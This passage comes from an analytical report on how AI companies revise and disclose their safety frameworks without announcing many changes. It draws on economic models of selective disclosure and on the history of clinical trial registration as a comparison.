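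Zhu then checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement. Zhu counted a change as "announced" if someone who read only that account would learn what had changed and in which direction, "partially announced" if the account gave only the general subject, and "silent" if the account didn't cover it. Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. The company described this in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence", which showed that the timing had changed but not that the discussions could become less frequent.

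The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company's account fails to identify. If M is the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number of partially announced ones, then:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

OpenAI made 42 material changes to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It announced 18 of them, partially announced 14 and did not announce the other 10. The unannounced changes were therefore 24% of the total, or 57% if the partially announced ones are included.

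Companies published some account of eight revisions. Across those eight, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%. The strict rate was lowest for Google DeepMind's change from version 3.0 to 3.1 (48%) and highest for Microsoft (86%). xAI has no rate because it published no account of any of its four revisions, which left its readers with the least help.

Companies loosened existing commitments much more often than they tightened them. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one way and looser in another, but leaving those cases out only lowers the share to 70%. The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them from Meta's 2026 revision. If they are included, loosened commitments make up a little under half of all material changes.

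Companies also seem to have been vaguer when they weakened a commitment than when they strengthened one. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the rates were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance, so companies seem to have touched on both kinds of change about equally often.

For example, Google DeepMind defined one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version of the definition compared progress with "historical rates" and gave no number. The company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

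OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework shows how much a company's summary can differ from a line-by-line comparison. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risks, but Zhu classified 30 of the 32 changes to existing commitments as weakenings. One of these replaced a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a looser clause about outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog covered it. Mowshowitz had already warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the changelog was incomplete.

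### Why a redline reveals more than a changelog

A redline is a copy of a document with every insertion and deletion marked. Software can produce one by comparing two texts, so no one has to remember a change or think it worth mentioning. In a narrative changelog, by contrast, the company usually groups changes by theme and explains its reasons. One theme can cover a dozen edits, and readers may understand the reasons without learning which promises changed.

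Anthropic has published redlines showing the changes in most revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu checked one in full, for the change from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described two "minor updates" that it said did not significantly change the substance, along with smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. The redline marked all five, but Anthropic's written summaries did not identify two of them. One of these two, which neither summary mentioned, changed the comparison that determines whether an internal model belongs in a risk report.

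Readers still have to interpret a redline. This one marked 15 passages, six of them purely editorial. It couldn't show which changes were important or, for two of the five, whether they made the policy stricter or looser. Zhu gives redlined revisions a silent rate of zero, which is generous to companies whose readers don't check every edit.

Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline would probably have marked almost everything. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and improve the policy where necessary. Its account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words and explained at length why it had dropped its unilateral promises to pause development. Yet of the 86 material changes, 58 were silent by the strict measure and 27 by the lenient one. For instance,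 Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1, which had the lowest silent rate, was only 358 words but listed six items. Across the eight revisions, the number of items correlated more closely with the silent rate than the word count did, although eight revisions are too few to be confident. Zhu recommends that companies list every material change and its direction. When a company rewrites a document completely, such a list would help readers more than a redline.

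Companies sometimes revise a disclosure without marking the change. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without giving them a new version number. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta had deleted the words "match or" from its framework's statement of scope and left the version number at 1.1. After the change, the framework covered only models that exceed the most capable existing ones, not those that match them.

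### How reliable are Zhu's figures?

The study's main weakness is the coding. Claude did the first pass and the repeat runs, and it is an AI model made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently.

The coders agreed well on which changes were material, but much less on whether a company had announced them. For announcements, two further Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial.

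During checking, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The rates also depend on what is counted. If each section of a framework counts once, however many commitments changed in it, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The study shows that readers can't rely on these summaries, though the eight revisions come from only six companies. Zhu also had no comparison group outside AI, so the study doesn't show that AI companies are unusually bad at writing them. Banks or drug companies may leave out just as many changes when they summarise their own policy revisions.

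Zhu also compared revisions before and after January 2026, when a California law began requiring large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. The strict rate was 60% for the three earlier revisions and 67% for the five later ones. This is weak evidence about the law because only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

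### Better science can also break a series

Some changes improve a disclosure but make it harder to compare with earlier ones. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test with ones it considered a stronger assessment, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. All of these changes have good scientific reasons, but better elicitation can raise a score even if the model hasn't changed.

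Rerunning an older model with the new prompts can solve this problem. Suppose a company's old model scored 40 with the old prompts, and its new model scores 60 with better ones. If the old model scores 55 with the better prompts, only five of the 20 points reflect a difference between the models. SecureBio's retest of o3 and o1 did much the same for the virology test.

New thresholds need a different fix. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The revision may well be an improvement, but readers who compare Anthropic's conclusions from before and after it need to know how the earlier models would have fared under the new threshold.

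A company can also weaken a promise without affecting its measurements. In its 2026 framework, Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and stated the change explicitly in the changelog. This change alone doesn't make Meta's test scores less comparable.

Dropping a risk category can end a series of disclosures altogether. Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that OpenAI's 2025 revision no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, so OpenAI had less reason to keep publishing comparable results on them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the revision as clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but not much of a commitment.

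OpenAI is changing the framework again. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting it because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The following month, it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. If the new framework defines that level differently, readers can compare later ratings with Astra's only if OpenAI explains the difference or rates Astra again.

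## Why do companies that are free to choose report different things?

When OpenAI finishes rewriting its Preparedness Framework, it will largely decide for itself how clearly to explain the changes. AI companies don't publish nearly complete system cards when no law sets the contents, although in 1981 two economists gave reasons to think that this kind of freedom does little harm. They argued that customers assume the worst of a silent seller, so every seller with something better to report will report it. The right remedy depends on why AI companies don't behave this way.

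### Why silence should not pay

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller who knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100. The buyer can count them after the sale. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", the buyer should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should expect an empty box. The seller therefore does best by printing the true number, even if it is a monopolist whose customers have never dealt with it before.

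*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but not falsify it. In equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman has no reason to withhold anything that matters.

The same reasoning works with test scores. Suppose a model's safety score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its developer gains in proportion to the score readers believe it has. If every developer stayed silent, readers would expect a score of 0.5, so developers above 0.5 would publish. Readers would then expect 0.25 from the silent ones, so developers between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too. The average of those still silent would then be 0.125, and this process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only a developer with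 a score of zero had nothing to gain from publishing.

Even this argument relies on some law. Grossman distinguishes laws that force sellers to disclose from laws against lying, and assumes that sellers don't lie. He also assumes that anyone can check a statement at almost no cost. That is true of a jeweller's claim about a diamond's weight, but not of a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", because it isn't clear what "best" means. A developer's count of refused requests is like the diamond's weight, at least if outsiders can repeat the test. The developer's conclusion that its safeguards are sufficient is closer to the doctor's claim.

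Grossman suggests a warranty for qualities that are hard to verify. A buyer can't easily judge a car's build quality but can see whether the car breaks down. If the seller won't promise full compensation for breakdowns, the buyer can infer that the car is poor. A warranty would work less well for catastrophic risks from AI, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

Milgrom also describes an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman makes only uninformative ones. He sets it aside because a real buyer would not ignore precise information. But this outcome is easier to imagine for a 200-page system card. If few customers read the biology chapter, its author has little commercial reason to make it informative.

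### What stops the unravelling

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) adds a cost of publishing, such as the value to rivals of the information. Let c be that cost and t the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Publishing earns it t − c. Silence earns it the average of all the scores below t, which is t/2. So:

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

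If publishing lowers every developer's payoff by 0.1, only those with scores below 0.2 stay silent, because for them the loss outweighs the benefit of publishing. So even when developers have an honest reason for secrecy, the worst results can be missing from the record.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops the assumption that readers know whether the company has the information. Milgrom had pointed out that his own result requires a buyer who can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". In AI, readers often can't tell whether a developer hid a result or never ran the test. Let p be the probability that it ran the test. The silent developers are then a mixture of those with no result, whose average score is 0.5, and those hiding a score below t. A developer is indifferent when its own score equals the average of this mixture:

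t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt], which gives t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If p, the share of developers with a test result, is 75%, then t, the score below which they hide it, is one third. Out of every 100 developers, 25 have no result and 25 are hiding one. The first group would score one half on average and the second scores one sixth, so the average for all 50 is one third. Readers can't tell the two groups apart, so they assume that average for any developer who reports nothing, and a developer who scored just below it is better off not reporting. If developers had to list every test they ran, even without the results, readers could see who was hiding one.

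Unravelling also stops if some readers are too trusting. Suppose publishing is free, but a share s of readers assumes that a silent developer is average, while the rest correctly expect t/2. Then:

t = s/2 + (1 − s)t/2, which gives t = s/(1 + s)

If half of the readers are trusting, developers with scores below one third stay silent. A publication cost of one sixth gives the same threshold, as does a 75% chance that the developer ran the test. So an outsider who sees only which results are missing can't tell which explanation is right.

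*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested readers' scepticism in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they said they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were right on average. This suggests that senders withheld information mostly because it worked, rather than because they misunderstood the game.

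Many receivers in the experiment were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information when they didn't get repeated feedback. People who read system cards seldom get such feedback, because they rarely learn what an unpublished test found. But regulators and large customers may be more suspicious than the experiment's participants. The experiment gives good reason to think that s is above zero, but it didn't measure s for readers of system cards, so the value of one half is only an illustration.

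AI developers also have to please different audiences. In Grossman's model, customers are identical, so they all rank products in the same order. But a high score on a hacking test may attract a security company and worry a regulator, so readers have no single worst score to assume when a developer doesn't publish its result. This may help explain why OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, a rating that was alarming but also evidence of a very capable model.

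### How selective silence destroys comparability

The effect gets worse when a report covers many subjects. Suppose readers care about ten, such as hacking, biology and privacy, and half the readers treat a missing score as average. Each developer's score on each subject is independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each developer then publishes all its scores above one third, or about 6.7 of the ten on average.

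The chance that two developers both publish their score on a given subject is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so readers can compare them on only about 4.4 of the ten subjects. On another 4.4, only one developer publishes, and on the remaining 1.1 neither does. With five developers, all five publish on only about 1.3 subjects. A customer can't compare even two developers on most subjects, although each developer has honestly published two-thirds of its scores and used ordinary methods.

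The comparisons that remain also make developers look better and more alike than they are. Published scores average 0.67, compared with 0.5 for all scores. The average gap between two developers is 0.22 on the subjects where both publish, but would be 0.33 if they published everything. Many of the widest gaps are missing because one developer did badly and left out its score.

Real scores are probably not independent. If a subject is difficult for every model, developers will all tend to omit it, which makes their reports overlap more. If all developers had identical scores, two reports would share 6.7 subjects instead of 4.4, making them more comparable but no more complete.

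Even fully sceptical readers don't prevent selective reporting if their attention is limited. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller reports the k most favourable. The buyer knows that the other facts are no better but doesn't learn what they are. Suppose two developers run the same ten tests and each puts its three best results in its summary. If their strengths are unrelated, the two summaries will have an average of 0.9 tests in common (3 × 3/10), even if both cards report all ten results later.

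### Choosing a format that is hard to compare

A developer can also publish a result in a form that readers can't easily compare with a rival's. *Price Competition under Limited Comparability* (Piccione and Spiegler, 2011) models this for prices. Two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make and is worth 1 to the consumer. Each firm chooses a price and a format for stating it, such as dollars or pounds. The consumer starts with one firm at random and switches only if the other's price is lower and the two formats are comparable.

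Suppose there are m formats and the consumer can compare prices only when both firms use the same one. In equilibrium, each firm picks a format at random, so the consumer can compare the prices with probability 1/m. A firm that charges the maximum price of 1 starts with the consumer half of the time and keeps the sale unless the consumer can compare. Its expected profit is therefore:

½ × (1 − 1/m) = (m − 1)/2m

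With one format, profit is zero, as in ordinary price competition between identical products. With two formats, each firm earns 0.25, and with ten it earns 0.45, close to the most they could earn if no comparison were possible. The firms can earn this without agreeing on anything or deceiving anyone about their prices, simply because the consumer often can't tell which price is lower.

Competition removes these profits completely only if there is one format that consumers can compare with every other. A firm with a slightly lower price can then easily show it by using that format, so its rival can't keep customers by choosing an obscure one.

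For this reason, partial standardisation can backfire. In an invented example of Piccione and Spiegler's model, firms choose among four complicated formats and two simple ones. Consumers can't compare one complicated format with another, but they have a 50% chance of being able to compare two different formats if at least one is simple. Each firm uses a simple format half of the time and earns 0.3125.

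If a regulator merges the two simple formats into one and leaves the complicated formats alone, two firms that both use the simple format can always be compared. A firm with a high price therefore has a stronger reason to avoid that format. The share of simple formats falls from a half to a third, and each firm's profit rises from 0.3125 to about 0.333. A regulator who standardised one easy benchmark and left developers free to emphasise others might get a similar result.

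The comparison with AI is loose. Piccione and Spiegler's model has identical products that differ only in price, while system cards report many qualities of products that really differ. AI customers can also run their own tests or consult an outside tester. Still, the virology test shows how a change of format can hide a difference between AI models. Researchers could also test Piccione and Spiegler's prediction that, when some formats are simpler than others, firms with low prices choose the simple ones and firms with high prices choose the complicated ones. If AI developers behave like this, they should use shared, familiar tests when their models do well and unusual tests when they do badly.

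### One company pays and others benefit

Reports can be hard to compare even if no developer wants to confuse anyone. To make its results comparable, a developer may have to rerun older models, pay human experts for a baseline, or repeat its tests with a rival's method, but much of the benefit goes to others. Reuel and colleagues note that people deciding whether to adopt a model commonly rely on published results, partly because running their own evaluations would take computing power. Rivals benefit too, because they can compare their own models with a well-documented result.

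Suppose each of five developers can spend 3 weeks of staff time matching its tests to a common method. Each developer that does so saves all five, including itself, 1 week each. If all five do the work, each spends 3 weeks and saves 5. But a developer's own work saves it only 1 week, no matter what the others do, so a developer that considers only its own staff time won't do it.

In this example, publishing a good common method doesn't solve the problem, because each developer would still save time by ignoring it. Publishing would be enough if the developers all wanted to use the same method and only had to agree on which one, as drivers have to agree on a side of the road. Here, someone has to make the method quicker to use, reward the developers that use it, or require all of them to use it.

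### Innocent reasons for differences

Immature measurement probably explains much of the difference. No taxonomy of AI's social impacts is widely accepted, and Reuel and colleagues had to choose between several for their own study. They rejected some as too detailed to apply, some as too general, and some because they covered only a model's behaviour. While specialists disagree about which subjects to cover, even candid developers won't all cover the same ones.

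The researchers also say that methods are inconsistent across leaderboards and that many evaluators report results with little context or statistical analysis. These weaknesses are common among people with no model to sell, so they aren't good evidence that a developer is hiding something. However, even when people in a new field have trouble deciding how to measure a risk, they can still report how many questions a test contained.

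Developers may also have different threat models, meaning accounts of who might cause harm and how. A developer that worries mainly about amateurs might test whether its model can guide a beginner through a known laboratory procedure. Another that worries about trained scientists might test whether its model can predict the results of new experiments. Each test suits its purpose, but the scores aren't comparable. If this is why their reports differ, the developers should be able to explain it in a few sentences, and they have little reason not to.

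Security is a good reason to withhold a test question that could help someone make a weapon. If a developer keeps such questions secret whether its model does well or badly, readers can't infer anything about the score from the omission. But if it publishes them only when the result is flattering, silence is a bad sign, as in Verrecchia's model.

Trade secrets, such as an elicitation method that took months to build, discourage disclosure in much the same way. Legal risk is a less innocent reason to withhold information. Reuel and colleagues think that developers have made little use of some forms of documentation probably because they worry about revealing that they may have used training data unlawfully.

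### Imitation and decoupling

These economic models treat each company as a single decision-maker. Sociologists of organisations pay more attention to what companies copy from each other and how they divide their work. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations facing uncertainty often copy others that seem successful, and so become more alike. AI developers are uncertain about how to assess catastrophic risks, so imitation should make their reports converge.

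As Zhu points out, the developers' safety frameworks have different names but all set out thresholds, tests and consequences. This similarity could come from copying, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit of May 2024 and the others could have used them as examples. It could also come from the shared public promises about AI safety that companies made at the summit.

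Imitation also doesn't explain why the details remain so different. Decoupling, an idea Zhu takes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan and from Nils Brunsson's work on organisational hypocrisy, fits better. An organisation decouples when the formal structure it shows outsiders differs from what it does. A developer under pressure to look responsible might adopt the expected headings and thresholds while its staff continue to work in their own way. Readers would then find different content under similar headings, such as two sections on biological risk that describe very different tests.

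Zhu compares decoupling with a more innocent mechanism, structural secrecy, which Diane Vaughan used to explain the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a specialised organisation, no department has all the information. The people who write a changelog describe the changes they intended and know about, and miss others. Structural secrecy would make the gaps in a changelog uneven, but it does not explain why unfavourable changes would be missing more often than favourable ones.

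Zhu finds some support for both explanations. Partial announcements fit structural secrecy, while the vaguer descriptions of weakened commitments, found in seven of the eight revisions, fit decoupling. But Zhu doesn't infer intent, and notes that the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about their new measures.

This comparison also can't detect decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense, which is a gap between what an organization displays and the work it does. Zhu compared a framework with the company's public account of its revision, and the company shows both to outsiders. Finding decoupling would require comparing a framework with internal test records and decisions.

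### Telling the explanations apart

No single explanation fits all the known differences between AI developers' reports.

| Explanation | What it fits | What it doesn't explain well |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing is costly because of security, rivals or legal risk | Missing example questions and elicitation details | Missing question counts and margins of error |
| Developers hide bad results from trusting readers | Less prominent bad news and missing cards | OpenAI's published "Critical" rating |
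| Developers avoid formats that are easy to compare | Different versions of one test, and tests nobody else can run | Developers that clearly disclose the format they used |
| Comparability mostly benefits others | Few models with results from more than one source | Omissions that would cost almost nothing to fix |
| Measurement is immature, or threat models differ | Changing tests and different risk categories | Less reporting on subjects that developers used to cover |
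| Developers imitate each other | The shared outline of safety frameworks | The differences in content beneath it |
| Display and practice are decoupled | Similar headings over different tests | Large differences in the headings themselves |

Outsiders could check whether developers hide low scores by running both the published and the omitted tests with the same method, so that better elicitation didn't distort the comparison. If developers hide scores below one third, the published scores should average about 0.67 and the hidden ones about 0.17. If they withhold results for security reasons whatever the score, or haven't worked out how to measure a risk, the averages should differ little. A large gap would be evidence of selection, but outsiders couldn't tell from it whether the cause was cost, trusting readers or doubt about which tests the developer had run.

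Researchers could test whether readers are too trusting by asking buyers to guess the score on an omitted test and then running the test. The guesses should be correct on average if buyers behave like the readers in Verrecchia's and Dye's models, and too high if buyers are too trusting. Researchers could also look at whether a developer agrees to show its methods to an independent reviewer in confidence. A developer that worries only about attackers or rivals has much less reason to refuse than one with a bad result to hide, especially if the reviewer will publish an overall conclusion.

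An outside body could help distinguish developers that want to save money or staff time from those that want to avoid comparison by offering to run a common set of tests for free and publish the scores. A developer that only wanted to save resources should accept, while one that benefited from confusion should resist. OpenAI let SecureBio test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and SecureBio published a report, which counts in OpenAI's favour. A stronger test of motives would require developers to agree to publication before they knew the scores. It would also need to include developers that publish very little, because the behaviour of the most cooperative companies doesn't explain why others stay silent.

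## Did compulsory registration make clinical trial results comparable and complete?

Doctors who relied on medical journals, like readers of system cards, couldn't tell a hidden result from a test that nobody had run. The solution was to register trials before anyone knew the results, so that readers could see when a result was missing. In the United States, registration was at first mostly voluntary. Leading journals then made it a condition of publication, and the law later required both registration and the reporting of results.

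### Missing trials and switched outcomes

Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013) write in *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* that results go missing when researchers never publish a trial, publish it late because the result was disappointing, or publish only some of the outcomes they had planned to measure.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles with the FDA's files on 74 trials. Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published in articles that presented them as positive, and only three were published as disappointing results. The articles therefore presented 48 of 51 trials (94%) as positive, while the FDA considered 38 of 74 (51%) positive.

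Researchers can turn a failed trial into a positive article by switching outcomes. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking statistically significant by luck. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who choose their primary outcome after seeing the data can present the lucky one as the main purpose of the trial. Readers can catch the switch if the researchers had to name their primary outcome beforehand in a public, dated entry.

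### From choice to law

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov and required sponsors to register trials for serious or life-threatening diseases, as Kaplan and Irvin (2015) describe in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. The site opened in 2000. Registration was voluntary for other trials.

Journals then applied much stronger pressure. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would refuse to publish unregistered trials. The policy took effect in 2005 and required researchers to register a trial's design before enrolling the first patient, as the editors explained in *Clinical Trial Registration* (Laine, Godlee and colleagues, 2007). Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005. The editors had no legal power, but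 drug companies and academics badly wanted to publish in these journals.

A sponsor could still register a trial without reporting the results. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 therefore required sponsors of many drug and device trials to submit results to ClinicalTrials.gov, even if no journal published them, generally within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The National Library of Medicine added a results database in 2008, and library staff and colleagues described it in *The ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2011).

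Under the law and a 2016 regulation that added detail to it, sponsors must report results even if the product never reaches the market, as Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* explains. This matters because bad trial results may be what kept the product off the market. Sponsors of newer trials must also upload the full trial plan and the statistical analysis plan. Phase 1 trials, which are small early studies, and feasibility studies of devices remain exempt.

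The law took practical effect in January 2018, more than ten years after Congress passed it, according to the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public tracker of overdue trials.

### What one record must contain

The Canadian company Duchesnay tested Diclegis, a drug for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy, in pregnant adolescents (trial NCT02045901). In March 2026, the FDA wrote to the company that the trial's results appeared to be missing. The law requires tables of patients' characteristics and outcomes, and Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors* lists the main parts of a results record. For this trial, those parts would be roughly the following.

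| Part of the record | What the sponsor of the Diclegis trial would enter |
|---|---|
| Participant flow | How many adolescents started and finished the trial in each group |
| Baseline characteristics | Their ages and other characteristics at the start, for each group and overall |
| Outcomes | For every primary and secondary outcome, the result in each group, with its unit and time of measurement |
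| Statistical tests | The appropriate tests of whether the groups differed by more than chance would explain |
| Adverse events | All serious harms in each group, and other harms above a set frequency |

The sponsor types these data into an online system, which flags empty compulsory fields, and then formally submits them. Library staff review the submission and might query an outcome with no unit, a group with more patients analysed than enrolled, or an average of 30 hours' sleep a day. If they find a major problem, they return the record with comments, and the 2016 rule gives the sponsor 25 days to correct it. Zarin, Ide and colleagues (2007) write in *Issues in the registration of clinical trials* that the registry's procedures aim to produce valid and informative records.

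The staff doing this review have the sponsor's entries but not the patients' records, so they can't audit the results. They can catch an impossible number, but they can't detect a plausible false one or tell whether the sponsor left out a patient's heart attack.

Duchesnay had entered results as recently as June 2022 but never completed the submission process, and the FDA explained in its letter that these preliminary steps don't count as submitting. Some of the data had therefore been in the government's system, where the public couldn't see them, for nearly four years.

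### Did the entries become easier to compare?

The journals' deadline produced a rush of registrations. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, compared the database on 20 May and 11 October. The number of entries rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, as HealthDay's *Policy Boosts Clinical Trial Registration in 2005* reported. By 2007 it had passed 36,000.

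Zarin and colleagues also looked at what sponsors wrote in two fields, one of which was the name of the treatment. In May, 10% of companies' entries for trials of treatments had a name too vague to identify the product, and by October only 2% did. Four drug companies were responsible for all the vague names. The improvement mattered because readers can't compare a trial with others if they can't tell which drug it tested.

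The other field was the primary outcome, which readers need to tell whether a trial later switched outcomes. Companies left this field blank for 24% of the 2,670 studies they registered between the two dates, and some of the remaining entries were much more specific than others. HealthDay (2005) quoted the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who was pleased with how many trials sponsors had registered, while the researchers wanted more detail about trials of new drugs.

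A vague entry makes it easy to switch outcomes. A sponsor that registers only "nausea" can later report the average score on a nausea scale, the change in that score since the start of the trial, or the share of women who improved by some amount, and it can choose which day's scores to use. Naming the scale, the calculation and the day in advance removes most of these choices.

This is a before-and-after comparison, but it covers less than five months, and the journals' deadline fell within that period. The deadline is probably what brought in more than 9,500 entries over one summer. It is less certain why the entries improved, since newly registered trials may have differed from older ones and library staff were also working on the records.

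Riveros and colleagues made a stronger comparison by looking at two reports of the same trial. They took a random sample of 600 late-stage drug trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov in March 2012 and searched for matching journal articles. Half of the 594 trials that qualified had no article, so the registry was the main public source of their results. For 202 trials, they compared the registry record with the article. They called a report complete if it had every item needed to pool the trial with others.

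| Part of the results | Complete in the registry | Complete in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients at each stage | 64% | 48% |
| Main result | 79% | 69% |
| Adverse events | 73% | 45% |
| Serious adverse events | 99% | 63% |

Better-run trials can't explain these differences, because each row compares two reports of the same 202 trials. Riveros and colleagues attribute them to templates with compulsory fields, but their study design can't separate the effect of the fields from that of the library's review. Companies funded 85% of the trials. Every sponsor in the sample had posted results, so the figures don't cover sponsors who hadn't.

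The registry records were less complete than the articles on matters that the registry's form largely left out. For instance, 65% of the articles reported how many patients the researchers had assessed for eligibility, compared with 1% of the registry records. Doctors need this number to judge whether the people in a trial resemble their own patients.

The form also had a default threshold of 5% for reporting harms that weren't serious. Almost all the registry records that left out some of these harms listed only the common ones. In the articles, some researchers did the same, while others reported only harms with a statistically significant difference between the groups. The registry's threshold excluded rare harms in the same way for each trial, but the articles were harder to compare because researchers had used different rules.

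Riveros and colleagues had both documents for all 202 trials but couldn't compare the main result in 96 of them. In 42 of these, the outcome was a yes-or-no event, such as a heart attack, and at least one document didn't give the number of events. Registry records often gave a percentage instead. The number of events matched in 27 of the 31 trials where both documents gave it.

Another 45 of the failures involved outcomes measured on a scale. In one trial, the registry gave average scores at the end of treatment (1.12 for the new treatment and 1.14 for the control), while the article gave average changes since the start (0.59 and 0.54). All four numbers may be correct, but a reader can't check one pair against the other.

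In other trials, one document gave a standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ from each other, and the other gave a standard error, which measures the uncertainty in their average. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients, so in a group of 100 it is one-tenth as large. A reader who confused the two would misjudge the result's precision by a factor of ten.

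These mismatches show the limits of making a field compulsory but letting the reporter choose the measure. Readers get a number, but two sponsors can report different kinds of number. Outcomes can differ in the same way. Two companies testing nausea drugs can each complete every field and still have used different scales on different days. Registration makes it easier to compare a trial with its own plan than with a rival's trial.

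### Did registration reduce the number of successes?

If researchers used to pick their outcomes after seeing the data, fewer trials should succeed once researchers have to name the outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin looked for this effect in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) had funded. Of these, 30 came out before 2000, none of them registered before publication, and 25 came out from 2000 onwards, all registered in advance.

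| Effect on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

The share of trials that found a benefit on their primary outcome fell from 57% before 2000 to 8% afterwards. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart disease. If researchers had been free to make those measures their primary outcomes, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials would have looked successful, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their original primary outcome. That is 48% to 56%, about the same as before 2000.

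Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall. The share of trials that used placebos barely changed (60% before and 64% after), so the fall does not reflect a shift to comparing drugs with effective treatments, which would have made a benefit harder to find. Industry influence does not explain it either, because companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and this would tend to produce more positive results. More precise trials should also have found more benefits.

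Better medical care may have made it harder for later trials to show a benefit. If patients in the control group now get good treatment for their blood pressure and cholesterol, a new drug has less left to improve. The NHLBI had also become more involved, taking a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Journals had begun to demand fuller reports at about the same time.

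The two groups of trials also measured different things. A count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables shows that about half of the earlier trials measured an intermediate sign, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, compared with four of the later ones. This difference doesn't account for the fall either, although lowering blood pressure is usually easier than preventing deaths. Among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks and similar events, 7 of the 14 earlier trials showed a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

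The timing of registration is a bigger problem. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as preregistered if its ClinicalTrials.gov entry predated *publication*. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before the registry opened in 2000, so the researchers can't have registered their outcomes there before those projects started. They may have registered them before seeing the results, which would still prevent them from switching outcomes, but the study doesn't show when each entry first named an outcome.

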